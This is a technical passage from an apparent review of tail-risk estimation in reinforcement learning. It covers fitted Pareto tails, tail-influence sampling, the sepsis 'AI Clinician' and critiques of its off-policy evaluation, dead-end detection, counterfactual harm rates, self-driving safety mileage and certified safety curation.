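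In sequential decisions, the excesses must describe the target policy, so records from another policy provide fewer useful ones. If only a fifth of the recorded drivers drove slowly and the target policy is always to drive slowly, 1,000 trips provide about 10 relevant excesses instead of 50, and the standard error for a shape of 0.1 rises to 0.35. Returns also have a floor when the horizon is fixed and rewards are bounded, so a positive fitted shape predicts impossible losses if the analyst extrapolates far enough.

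### Experiments with fitted tails

Researchers in reinforcement learning have mostly used extreme value theory to train cautious policies, and have tested it in simulators. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds a generalized Pareto tail to a neural network that learns the distribution of returns. The algorithm fits the tail to the network's estimates above the 96th percentile of loss rather than to recorded returns, so a disaster missing from those estimates will also be missing from the fitted tail.

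The algorithm was tested on three simulated robots. Whenever a robot exceeded a limit on its speed or angle, it had a 5% chance of a large penalty at that step. Agents with the Pareto tail exceeded the limit 2.9% to 3.7% of the time, compared with 11% to 56% for three other risk-averse methods. Their CVaR at 5% was also higher on all three robots, but the differences were small compared with the variation among the five trained agents. On one robot, they earned a total reward of 173, compared with 588 for the best of the other methods.

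An agent that spends 100 steps over the limit has a 99.4% chance of at least one penalty, so the experiment tests learning from scarce examples of a disaster rather than from data that contains no examples.

Somavaji NS and colleagues also prove that fitting a Pareto tail reduces the variance of extreme quantile estimates, but they assume the fit uses as many samples as the method it is compared with. In fixed records, the tail is fitted only to the 4% of samples above the 96th percentile. For the loss that 1% of trajectories exceed, their formulas imply a 97% reduction in variance with equal numbers of samples, but only a 24% reduction when the fit uses only that 4%.

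Davar and colleagues apply the method to the total cost of each trajectory. Their algorithm simulates many trajectories under the current policy, estimates CVaR from a fitted tail, repeats this with slightly altered policies, and adjusts the policy to reduce CVaR. In the first test, costs followed a generalized Pareto distribution exactly, so the method's main assumption was true. The researchers defined the tail as the highest 0.2% of costs and simulated 2,000 trajectories per round, which left the standard estimate with four observations. The algorithm found a good policy faster with the fitted tail than with the standard estimate, and this advantage grew as the tail became heavier.

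The second test was more realistic. A simulated bank had sold an option on a stock and had to decide how much of its exposure to hedge over 26 weeks. The tail was the worst 0.1% of outcomes, so 1,000 simulated price paths gave the standard estimate only one observation. The fitted tail produced much smaller errors than the standard estimate, especially with 1,000 paths rather than 10,000, though neither method converged to the best policy. Davar and colleagues say the algorithm could also use real data, but all their experiments used simulated data.

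Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, extend the algorithm to neural networks. Their network hedges an option once a day for 63 days while the stock price occasionally jumps. They trained one network with the fitted tail and another with the standard estimate of CVaR at 0.1%, then compared hedging losses on two sets of new simulated paths:

| Test paths | Measure | Standard estimate | Fitted tail |
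|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 general | Mean loss | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| | 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| | Largest loss | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| 3,000 extreme | Mean loss | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| | 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| | Largest loss | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The extreme paths were those where the option's payoff was in its highest 0.1%. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn that the large improvement on these paths does not mean overall risk fell by as much. In a separate comparison on general paths, the two methods reached similar CVaR after about 20 rounds of training. Jumps were also well represented in training, since about 2.5% of paths contain one. Even the smallest training set, with 50,000 paths, would have included more than 1,200 with jumps.

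Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a fitted tail to keep simulated robots within a cost limit. In their tests, average costs stayed within the limit even when they fitted the tail to as few as 10 or 20 samples. But they set the threshold at the mean cost, far below the range where the theorem applies, and they acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme and ordinary costs are close together.

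Their method also reuses costs from earlier policies, so it comes closest of these four to working from old records. It multiplies each old cost by the ratio of the two policies' action probabilities. The results can include costs that never occur, as with multiplied returns in importance sampling. Reusing costs made the fitted tail less variable, but not necessarily more accurate.

### Catastrophes with a separate cause

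On the route, a crash is a different kind of outcome from even a very slow trip. Suppose the road is much safer, with a one-in-100,000 chance of a crash at each place and about one in 5,000 per trip. If the analyst has 1,000 recorded trips, the chance that none ended in a crash is 82%. Completed trips now return 20 minus a penalty for delays. In 5% of trips this penalty is above 5, and the amounts above 5 follow a generalized Pareto distribution with scale 1 and shape 0.1.

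The fitted tail puts the one-in-10,000 delay cost at 13.6, so the estimated VaR at 0.01% is 6.4. The true VaR is −100, because two trips in 10,000 end in a crash. Even a shape parameter of 0.4 would give an estimate of only −12.5. The fitted curve would pass a goodness-of-fit test because it describes delays correctly. More crash-free trips would make the estimated tail of delays more precise but would not bring the VaR estimate any closer to −100. They would also lower the 95% upper bound on the chance of a crash, but after the first 1,000 trips that bound is still 0.3% per trip, too high to rule out a VaR of −100 at 0.01%.

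Adding a few recorded crashes to the fit would not solve the problem. Every crash has the same loss, so if the threshold is between the largest delay and the crash loss, all the excesses are equal. The theorem does not apply to such a distribution. With a lower threshold, one curve would have to describe both delays and crashes.

Extrapolation is more plausible when the catastrophe is an extreme value of something measurable. For example, an analyst might record the smallest gap between a vehicle and any other on each trip, then extrapolate to a gap of zero. That could estimate the risk of collisions that resemble close passes, but not the risk of a crash caused by brake failure on an empty road.

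### Testing the transitions that matter most

An analyst who can query a simulator, or test a component on its own, can start testing in the state where something might go wrong instead of waiting for rare outcomes to appear in complete trajectories. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide a limited number of such tests among state-action pairs when the policy is fixed.

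For each pair $g$, they define an influence $\sigma_g$, which is the standard deviation of the effect that one random observation from that pair has on the CVaR estimate. If a policy uses the same pair at several steps, the influence combines all the effects. With $n_g$ tests of each pair, the mean squared error is approximately

$$\sum_g \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g},$$

and it is smallest when the number of tests is proportional to $\sigma_g$.

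Suppose one bend on the route has a 10% chance of a crash and the other nineteen places have a 0.1% chance each. For CVaR at 25%, the best plan assigns 36% of the tests to the bend and 3.4% to each other place. Its mean squared error is about a third of what testing all places equally would give.

A state that is visited often or has varied rewards may still matter little for the tail. In an example from Bourigault and colleagues, a policy chooses at random among ten actions with the same mean and variance of reward. One action returns 0 with probability 10% and 5/9 otherwise. The other nine return 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. The cutoff for the worst 10% of outcomes is 1/3, and only the first action can return less. Concentrating the tests on that action reduces the mean squared error to a tenth of what it would be if all ten were tested equally.

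The analyst doesn't know the influences in advance. Tail-Influence Sampling estimates them from a small pilot sample of every pair, then allocates new tests based on those estimates, reserving some for all pairs. The method's weak point is that the pilot can miss rare outcomes. If a transition leads to disaster once in 1,000 times, 50 pilot tests have a 95% chance of missing the disaster, and the method may then treat the transition as harmless. A safer version averages this allocation with one based on how often the policy visits each pair.

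In a cliff-walking simulation with 20 decisions, the basic method's mean squared error for CVaR at 10% was 76% lower than that of complete trajectories with the same number of simulated transitions, and 41% lower than when tests were allocated according to estimated visits. In a controlled test with ten pairs, the method's error was 16% to 22% of that from equal testing when one pair determined the tail. When all ten pairs mattered equally, noise in the pilot made its error 4.3 to 5.4 times as large as that from equal testing.

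A special score for the tail is sometimes unnecessary. Bourigault and colleagues prove that if every trajectory either reaches the maximum return or falls short with a probability below $\alpha$, CVaR is a simple function of the mean:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G)=\frac{E[G]-(1-\alpha)\,G_{\max}}{\alpha}.$$

On the original route, where the mean is $-1.85$, CVaR at 25% is $(-1.85-0.75\times20)/0.25=-67.4$. Only the mean in this formula has to be estimated, so the best tests for estimating the mean are also the best for estimating CVaR. In tests on reviews of financial calculations by language models, where errors were often this rare, allocating by influence on the mean did as well or better.

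The guarantees assume a fixed, finite set of states and actions, independent tests, and a CVaR cutoff that stays the same under small errors in the probabilities. They describe what happens as the number of tests grows in one fixed environment, and do not ensure good results when disasters are too rare for the number of tests available.

### Following a few levels of bad luck

*Quantile Propagation Planning for Budgeted Tail-Risk Evaluation* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2026) saves simulator runs by replacing random disturbances with five fixed ones, at the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% levels. Each run stays at one level, so every step of the 95% run has a disturbance that only 5% of disturbances exceed. At each step, the method draws a line through the five costs, computes the mean and CVaR from it, and adds up the results over the trajectory.

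Using the same quantile level at every step assumes that bad luck persists. If each of twenty steps adds an independent standard normal disturbance, taking the 95% quantile at every step gives a total of 32.9, while the true 95% quantile of the sum is 7.4. Han and colleagues prove that assuming persistence never understates the tail cost when the system is linear with no negative coefficients and the costs rise at a steady or increasing rate. The resulting upper bound can be very loose. In their model of a battery serving an electrical load, CVaR at 10% was 302.9 with persistent disturbances and 8.8 with independent ones.

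The method can also overestimate the return, because it holds the cost constant beyond the 5% and 95% levels. If only the worst 1% of disturbances at each place on the route cause a crash, all five runs arrive safely and the estimated return is 20. The ten learned quantiles fail in the same way, and running the five levels again would not reveal the error.

Han and colleagues used the method to choose actions in a system that could overload and in an inventory problem. The table shows the average cost of the worst 10% of runs, where lower is better:

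| Problem | Five fixed levels | 5 random runs | 20 random runs | 50 random runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | −4.8 | −2.0 | −4.1 | −4.7 |
| Inventory | 163.6 | 209.0 | 130.0 | 113.2 |

On the overload problem, which the researchers designed so that its danger lay in the tail, the five levels did about as well as 50 random runs, but their advantage over five random runs was not statistically significant. On the inventory problem, 20 random runs were clearly better. The method also requires a model of how the system responds and the distribution of its disturbances.

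Neither method corrects a wrong simulator. If an analyst builds one from crash-free trips alone, a million queries may never produce a crash. Tests of the physical system can add what the records lack. For example, an engineer on a test track could discover the brake overheating described earlier by performing the same manoeuvre fifteen times in a row. A simulator could also reproduce the failure if its state includes brake temperature.

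## Worst-case estimates in medicine, driving and safety benchmarks

A hospital has to judge a new treatment policy from old records because it cannot deliberately cause dangerous failures in patients, as an engineer can by overheating a vehicle's brakes on a test track. The best-known attempt to do so concerns sepsis, a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ failure.

### The AI Clinician

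Many patients with sepsis receive intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and doctors vary widely in the doses they give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) learned a dosing policy from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours, and clustered the patients' measurements into 750 states. Each action combined one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.99.

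They built 500 candidate policies from different random selections of 80% of the records, and used importance weights on the other 20% to estimate each policy's mean return. They then chose the policy with the highest 95% lower confidence bound. Once they had built enough candidates, this bound exceeded the doctors' 95% upper bound. On separate records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units, the estimated value was 84.5 for the chosen policy and 56.9 for the doctors.

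The bound describes the average patient, so it gives little information about the worst outcomes. The winner's curse also weakened it, since on average about 25 of 500 such bounds will be too high. The second set of hospitals provides a check on this, but the result also depended on how the researchers modelled the doctors' behaviour. When they kept the policy fixed and modelled the doctors in 500 different ways, the policy's lower bound exceeded the doctors' upper bound in only 66.4% of cases.

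A rough calculation from Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, shows how optimistic the estimate was. If a fraction $m$ of patients die after about $T$ steps, the mean return is about $\gamma^T(100-200m)$. With 13 steps, the average in their Boston data, the doctors' return of 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 18%, close to the 16.4% recorded in the second set of hospitals. The policy's return of 84.5 corresponds to about 2%. Reducing mortality that much by changing two treatments would be extraordinary, especially since Komorowski and colleagues note that 10 to 15 years of attempts to develop new treatments had failed to reduce sepsis mortality.

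### How many patients an estimate uses

Gottesman and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the AI Clinician article, published their warning five months before it. They had learned a similar policy and tried to evaluate it on 3,855 test patients. On average, only 25 of those patients had received exactly the treatments the policy would have chosen throughout their stay, and all the others had a weight of zero. The 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps instead of 13. Even for a policy that always took the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had a nonzero weight.

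When weights are unequal without being zero, analysts summarise them by the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is $n$ if all $n$ weights are equal, but only 3.9 if one patient out of 100 has a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 1. It can't exceed the number of patients with non-zero weights, so it was at most about 25 in the test by Gottesman and colleagues. Even if 25 patients all survived, the 95% upper bound on mortality would be 11.3%. The worst 5% of 25 patients is about one person.

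Komorowski and colleagues avoided zero weights by evaluating a version of their policy that took the recommended action 99% of the time and other actions 1% of the time. But this raises the effective sample size only slightly. If doctors chose the recommended action half the time and spread their other choices evenly, a single departure from it would make a patient's weight 99 times smaller than if the doctor had followed it.

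*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) compares newer policies with time steps of one, two, four and eight hours, using 18,377 stays with 15% set aside for testing. For the more stable of the two kinds of policy studied, the effective sample size was 306 to 341 with eight-hour steps and only 26 to 50 with one-hour steps, because shorter steps mean more decisions on which the policy and the doctors can differ.

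One of these policies had an estimated survival rate of 96.3% on the hourly data, compared with 94.1% for the doctors. Its effective sample size was 47, and among 47 patients those rates correspond to 1.7 and 2.8 deaths. Another had an estimated survival rate of 96.9% but an effective sample size of 2.2. Across the candidates, estimated survival was close to 100% when the effective sample size was small and fell as the sample size grew. Sun and Tang therefore required a minimum effective sample size when choosing policies, though they set the minimum by hand.

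A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but a higher one is weak reassurance, because the formula uses only the weights that happen to be in the data. With the 10,000 coin-tossing drivers, for example, the effective sample size would often be 10 or more, even though usually the only trips with any weight are crashes.

### States and hidden causes

The estimates also depend on how the analyst defines a state. Gottesman and colleagues grouped patients into 100 clusters, learned a policy, and then repeated the process with different random starting points for the clustering. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues objected that the AI Clinician's four-hour steps could miss rapid changes in a patient's condition. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues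 (2019) responded with further details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

Hidden confounding, where an unrecorded cause influenced both the treatment and the outcome, is harder to fix. Suppose half the patients in one recorded state are sicker than the rest, but the records don't show it. Mortality is 40% among the sicker patients and 10% among the others, whether or not they receive a certain drug. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the sicker patients and 20% of the others, so recorded mortality is 34% with the drug and 16% without it. An analyst would predict 16% mortality if no one received the drug, but the true figure is 25%. More data would not reveal the error, and neither would the effective sample size, which would be about 5,000 for 10,000 records.

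Gottesman and colleagues found signs of this problem in real records. A policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors scored highest on one weighted estimate, because the patients who had received neither were less ill. They also examined a popular check that plots mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual doses. Komorowski and colleagues had used this check and found the lowest mortality where the doses matched. But Gottesman and colleagues got similar curves for a policy that gave no treatment and for one that chose treatments at random, because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often.

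In some cases, other measurements can stand in for the missing information. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) develops such a method and tests it on a sepsis simulator with 2,880 states but only 1,440 distinct observations. The measurements must carry enough information about what is hidden, and checking this again requires medical knowledge as well as data.

Hospitals would probably use such a policy to advise doctors, who could ignore it. Patients' treatment would then depend on how doctors responded to the advice, and the old records don't show that response. Researchers have begun to study it directly. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* uses 24 patient scenarios with suggestions from the AI Clinician, and Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) address the same issue in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence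 Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*.

### Patients who can no longer be saved

In 2021, Mehdi Fatemi and colleagues proposed a more modest use of sepsis records, which is to identify treatments to avoid. They defined a medical dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever doctors do next. To find dead ends, they gave death a reward of −1 and everything else a reward of 0, with no discounting, and estimated the value of each treatment if all later treatment were the best possible:

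$$Q_D(s,a) = E\big[r + \max_{a'} Q_D(S',a')\big].$$

The lowest achievable chance of death after treatment $a$ is then $-Q_D(s,a)$. If this chance is 100% for every treatment, the state is a dead end. Their safety rule limits the probability of choosing treatment $a$ to $1+Q_D(s,a)$, so a treatment with at least an 80% chance of death should be chosen at most 20% of the time. They trained a second network to estimate the chance of survival and used it to confirm the first network's warnings. They reported that dead ends exist among real sepsis patients, and that doctors sometimes gave treatments the rule would discourage.

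In 2023, Taylor Killian and colleagues developed a risk-sensitive version that learns the whole distribution of returns and raises the alarm based on CVaR. They reported warnings 10 hours earlier on average and a 20% increase in detection. Part of such a gain can come from setting the alarm to go off at a lower chance of death. When the return is −1 for death and 0 for survival, and the chance of death is $p$, CVaR at level $\alpha$ is $-p/\alpha$, down to a minimum of −1. A 20% chance of death therefore gives a CVaR of −0.8 at the 25% level, and an analyst could get the same alarm from the ordinary estimate by lowering the chance of death that triggers it.

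Patient records can make a state look hopeless when it is not. If five patients reached a state and all died, the 95% upper bound on the chance of survival is still 45.1%. Doctors may also have stopped treatment because they thought a patient would die, which makes the death look unavoidable. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients whose treatment had apparently been withdrawn, so that these cases would not distort their policy.

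Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea for robots in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*. They call a state infeasible if every policy starting there will eventually break a safety limit. Their method is designed to increase reward in states that appear feasible and reduce violations in the others. It met the limits on safety violations in every task they evaluated from DSRL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots. However, it estimates feasibility from recorded actions, so it may classify a state as infeasible because the recordings lack the action that would have prevented the violation.

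### Harm to individual patients

A policy can also improve the average outcome while making some patients worse off than another treatment would have. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the harm rate of a treatment $a$, compared with a reference treatment $a'$, as

$$P\big(Y(a) < Y(a') \mid s\big),$$

where $Y(a)$ is the outcome a patient would have under $a$. In their example, four patients each have two treatment decisions. Surgery both times gives a total outcome of 30 and a harm rate of one half. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and a harm rate of one quarter.

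Harm in this sense differs from tail risk because it depends on how the patient would have fared under the alternative treatment. A patient who would have died under either treatment is in the tail but has not been harmed. A patient with an excellent outcome has been harmed if the alternative would have made it slightly better.

Nobody can observe the same patient under both treatments, so the data cannot determine the harm rate even if there is no hidden confounding. Li and colleagues assume a correlation $\rho$ between the two outcomes. If both are normally distributed, with means $r(a)$ and $r(a')$ and standard deviations $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_{a'}$, the harm rate is

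$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r(a')-r(a)}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_{a'}^2-2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_{a'}}}\right).$$

Suppose surgery is better by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 2. The harm rate is 40% if $\rho=-1$, 36% if $\rho=0$ and 13% if $\rho=0.9$, and it falls to zero as $\rho$ approaches 1. All of these rates are consistent with the same records, and Li and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of correlations.

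One study used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients to test a policy that subtracts a penalty for estimated harm. The estimated harm rate fell from 26.8% under an ordinary learned policy to between 6.5% and 13.0%, while the mean outcome fell from 6.1 to between 4.9 and 5.7. These figures are less certain than they look because the weights correct for the treatment at each decision but not for the different states the new policy would lead to. The ordinary policy's harm rate is also 26.8% at all three correlations tested, although the formula implies that it should change.

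### Failure-free distance for vehicles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in 2016 how far self-driving vehicles would have to travel to demonstrate that they are safe. If failures occur independently with probability $p$ per mile, the chance of $n$ miles without one is about $e^{-pn}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle's rate is no higher, it would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. By the formula used for zero deaths, showing that at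 most one trip in 100,000 ends in a crash takes about 300,000 crash-free trips.

Developers also change their software much more often than every 12 years, and records from an older version describe a different policy. They therefore combine driving logs with simulation, using the logs to estimate how often a dangerous situation arises and the simulator to estimate how often it ends in a crash. Suppose another car cuts in closely once every 10,000 miles, and 20 out of 100,000 simulated cut-ins cause a crash. The crash rate from cut-ins is then two per 100 million miles. One million logged miles would contain about 100 cut-ins, enough to estimate their frequency to within roughly 20%. The vehicle would have to drive 50 million miles on average to have one such crash.

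Shuo Feng and colleagues used a more elaborate version in 2023. They trained simulated drivers, based on recorded traffic, to make dangerous manoeuvres more often than real drivers do, then used importance weights to correct the resulting crash rate. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Engineers at the self-driving company Waymo had earlier reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers involved with their software. The software avoided the crash in all 52 simulations where it replaced the driver who had started the chain of events. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but it doesn't cover new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

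The main weakness of these combined estimates is that the logs may lack some situations. A situation that never appears in one million logged miles could still occur as often as three times per million miles. If it always caused a crash, at that rate it would add 150 times as much risk as the cut-ins. The other simulated drivers also have to react realistically, since a driver that only repeats its recorded path will not brake for a vehicle that behaves differently from the one in the log.

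### Certifying the training data

Simulated robots allow a more direct test, because researchers can run the finished policy and see what happens. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, give a guarantee for the data from which a policy learns. Each DSRL trajectory has a total cost for unsafe behaviour, and a trajectory counts as unsafe if its cost exceeds a budget. Their method has four steps:

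1. A neural network learns to score safety from pairs of short clips, each labelled only with which clip is safer. A trajectory's score is the average over its states.
2. The analyst draws 200 trajectories at random and finds out whether each one exceeded the budget.
3. Starting with the top 15% of scores, the method tests lower and lower cutoffs. At each one, it asks whether the sample would contain so few unsafe trajectories if more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the selection were unsafe. It stops at the first cutoff that fails the test, and refuses to certify anything if the first cutoff fails.
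4. A policy learns to copy the selected trajectories.

The chance of certifying a selection in which more than a fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories are unsafe is at most $\delta$. Haroon and Fleming used $\alpha=25\%$ and $\delta=10\%$. Like the conformal guarantees, this one is an average over possible samples, so the chance that a certificate is wrong once it has been issued can be higher than $\delta$. For a simulated four-legged robot, fewer than 1% of samples led to a certificate, but all of those certificates were wrong.

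The method certified its selection on four of fifteen tasks. The resulting policies kept their mean cost within budget on twelve, including some that were not certified. Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, was one of the three failures and was not certified. The network correctly ordered 99.6% of held-out pairs of clips, although these were easy pairs, taken from the lowest-cost and highest-cost quarters of the data. Only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well under the 25% limit. Yet the policy's mean cost was 58.9 (±62 across five training runs), against a budget of 20. That figure is imprecise, but a policy trained only on trajectories known to be within budget also exceeded the budget, with a mean cost of 36.8. A policy trained on safe examples can still be unsafe because copying errors build up over a run.

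A policy's mean cost can be within budget even if many of its runs exceed it. Haroon and Fleming pooled the test runs from all fifteen tasks and estimated a 22.4% chance of exceeding the budget in a single run, compared with 62.7% for policies that copied all the data.

They also tested a return-conditioned model that accepts a target cost. On one navigation task, the actual mean cost was 100.4 with a target of 5 and 101.2 with a target of 25, so a user could infer almost nothing from the target about what the robot would do.

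### Checking tail estimates against outcomes

Neither Komorowski and colleagues nor Sun and Tang could compare their estimates with the outcomes of patients treated under their policies, because they had only old records. Even after deployment, a tail estimate is slow to check. Suppose a hospital predicts that 5% of patients will have a return below a certain value, then treats 100 patients, so it expects five such outcomes. If it rejects the prediction only when it sees ten or more, it will wrongly reject a correct prediction about 3% of the time, but it will miss a true rate of 10% about 45% of the time. For a predicted 1% tail, 100 patients will include no such outcome 37% of the time. CVaR is even harder to check, because the hospital would have to estimate the average severity from those few cases.

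Banks have more practice with this kind of check. Under the Basel Committee's 1996 rules, a bank compares its daily losses over 250 trading days with a limit that it expects them to exceed on 1% of days, or 2.5 times on average. Up to four exceedances raise no concern. If the true rate is 2%, the bank will still have four or fewer 44% of the time. A treatment that lasts several days produces only one return per patient, so collecting 250 returns can take far longer than the year a bank needs.

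Pooling results across hospitals helps somewhat. If 50 hospitals each make their own prediction that 5% of patients will have bad outcomes, and each treats 100 patients, they should see about 250 bad outcomes among 5,000 patients, enough to measure the overall rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. But one hospital's overly optimistic predictions could cancel out another's overly pessimistic ones, and with only about five expected bad outcomes each, the hospitals could not reliably tell which of them had made which error.
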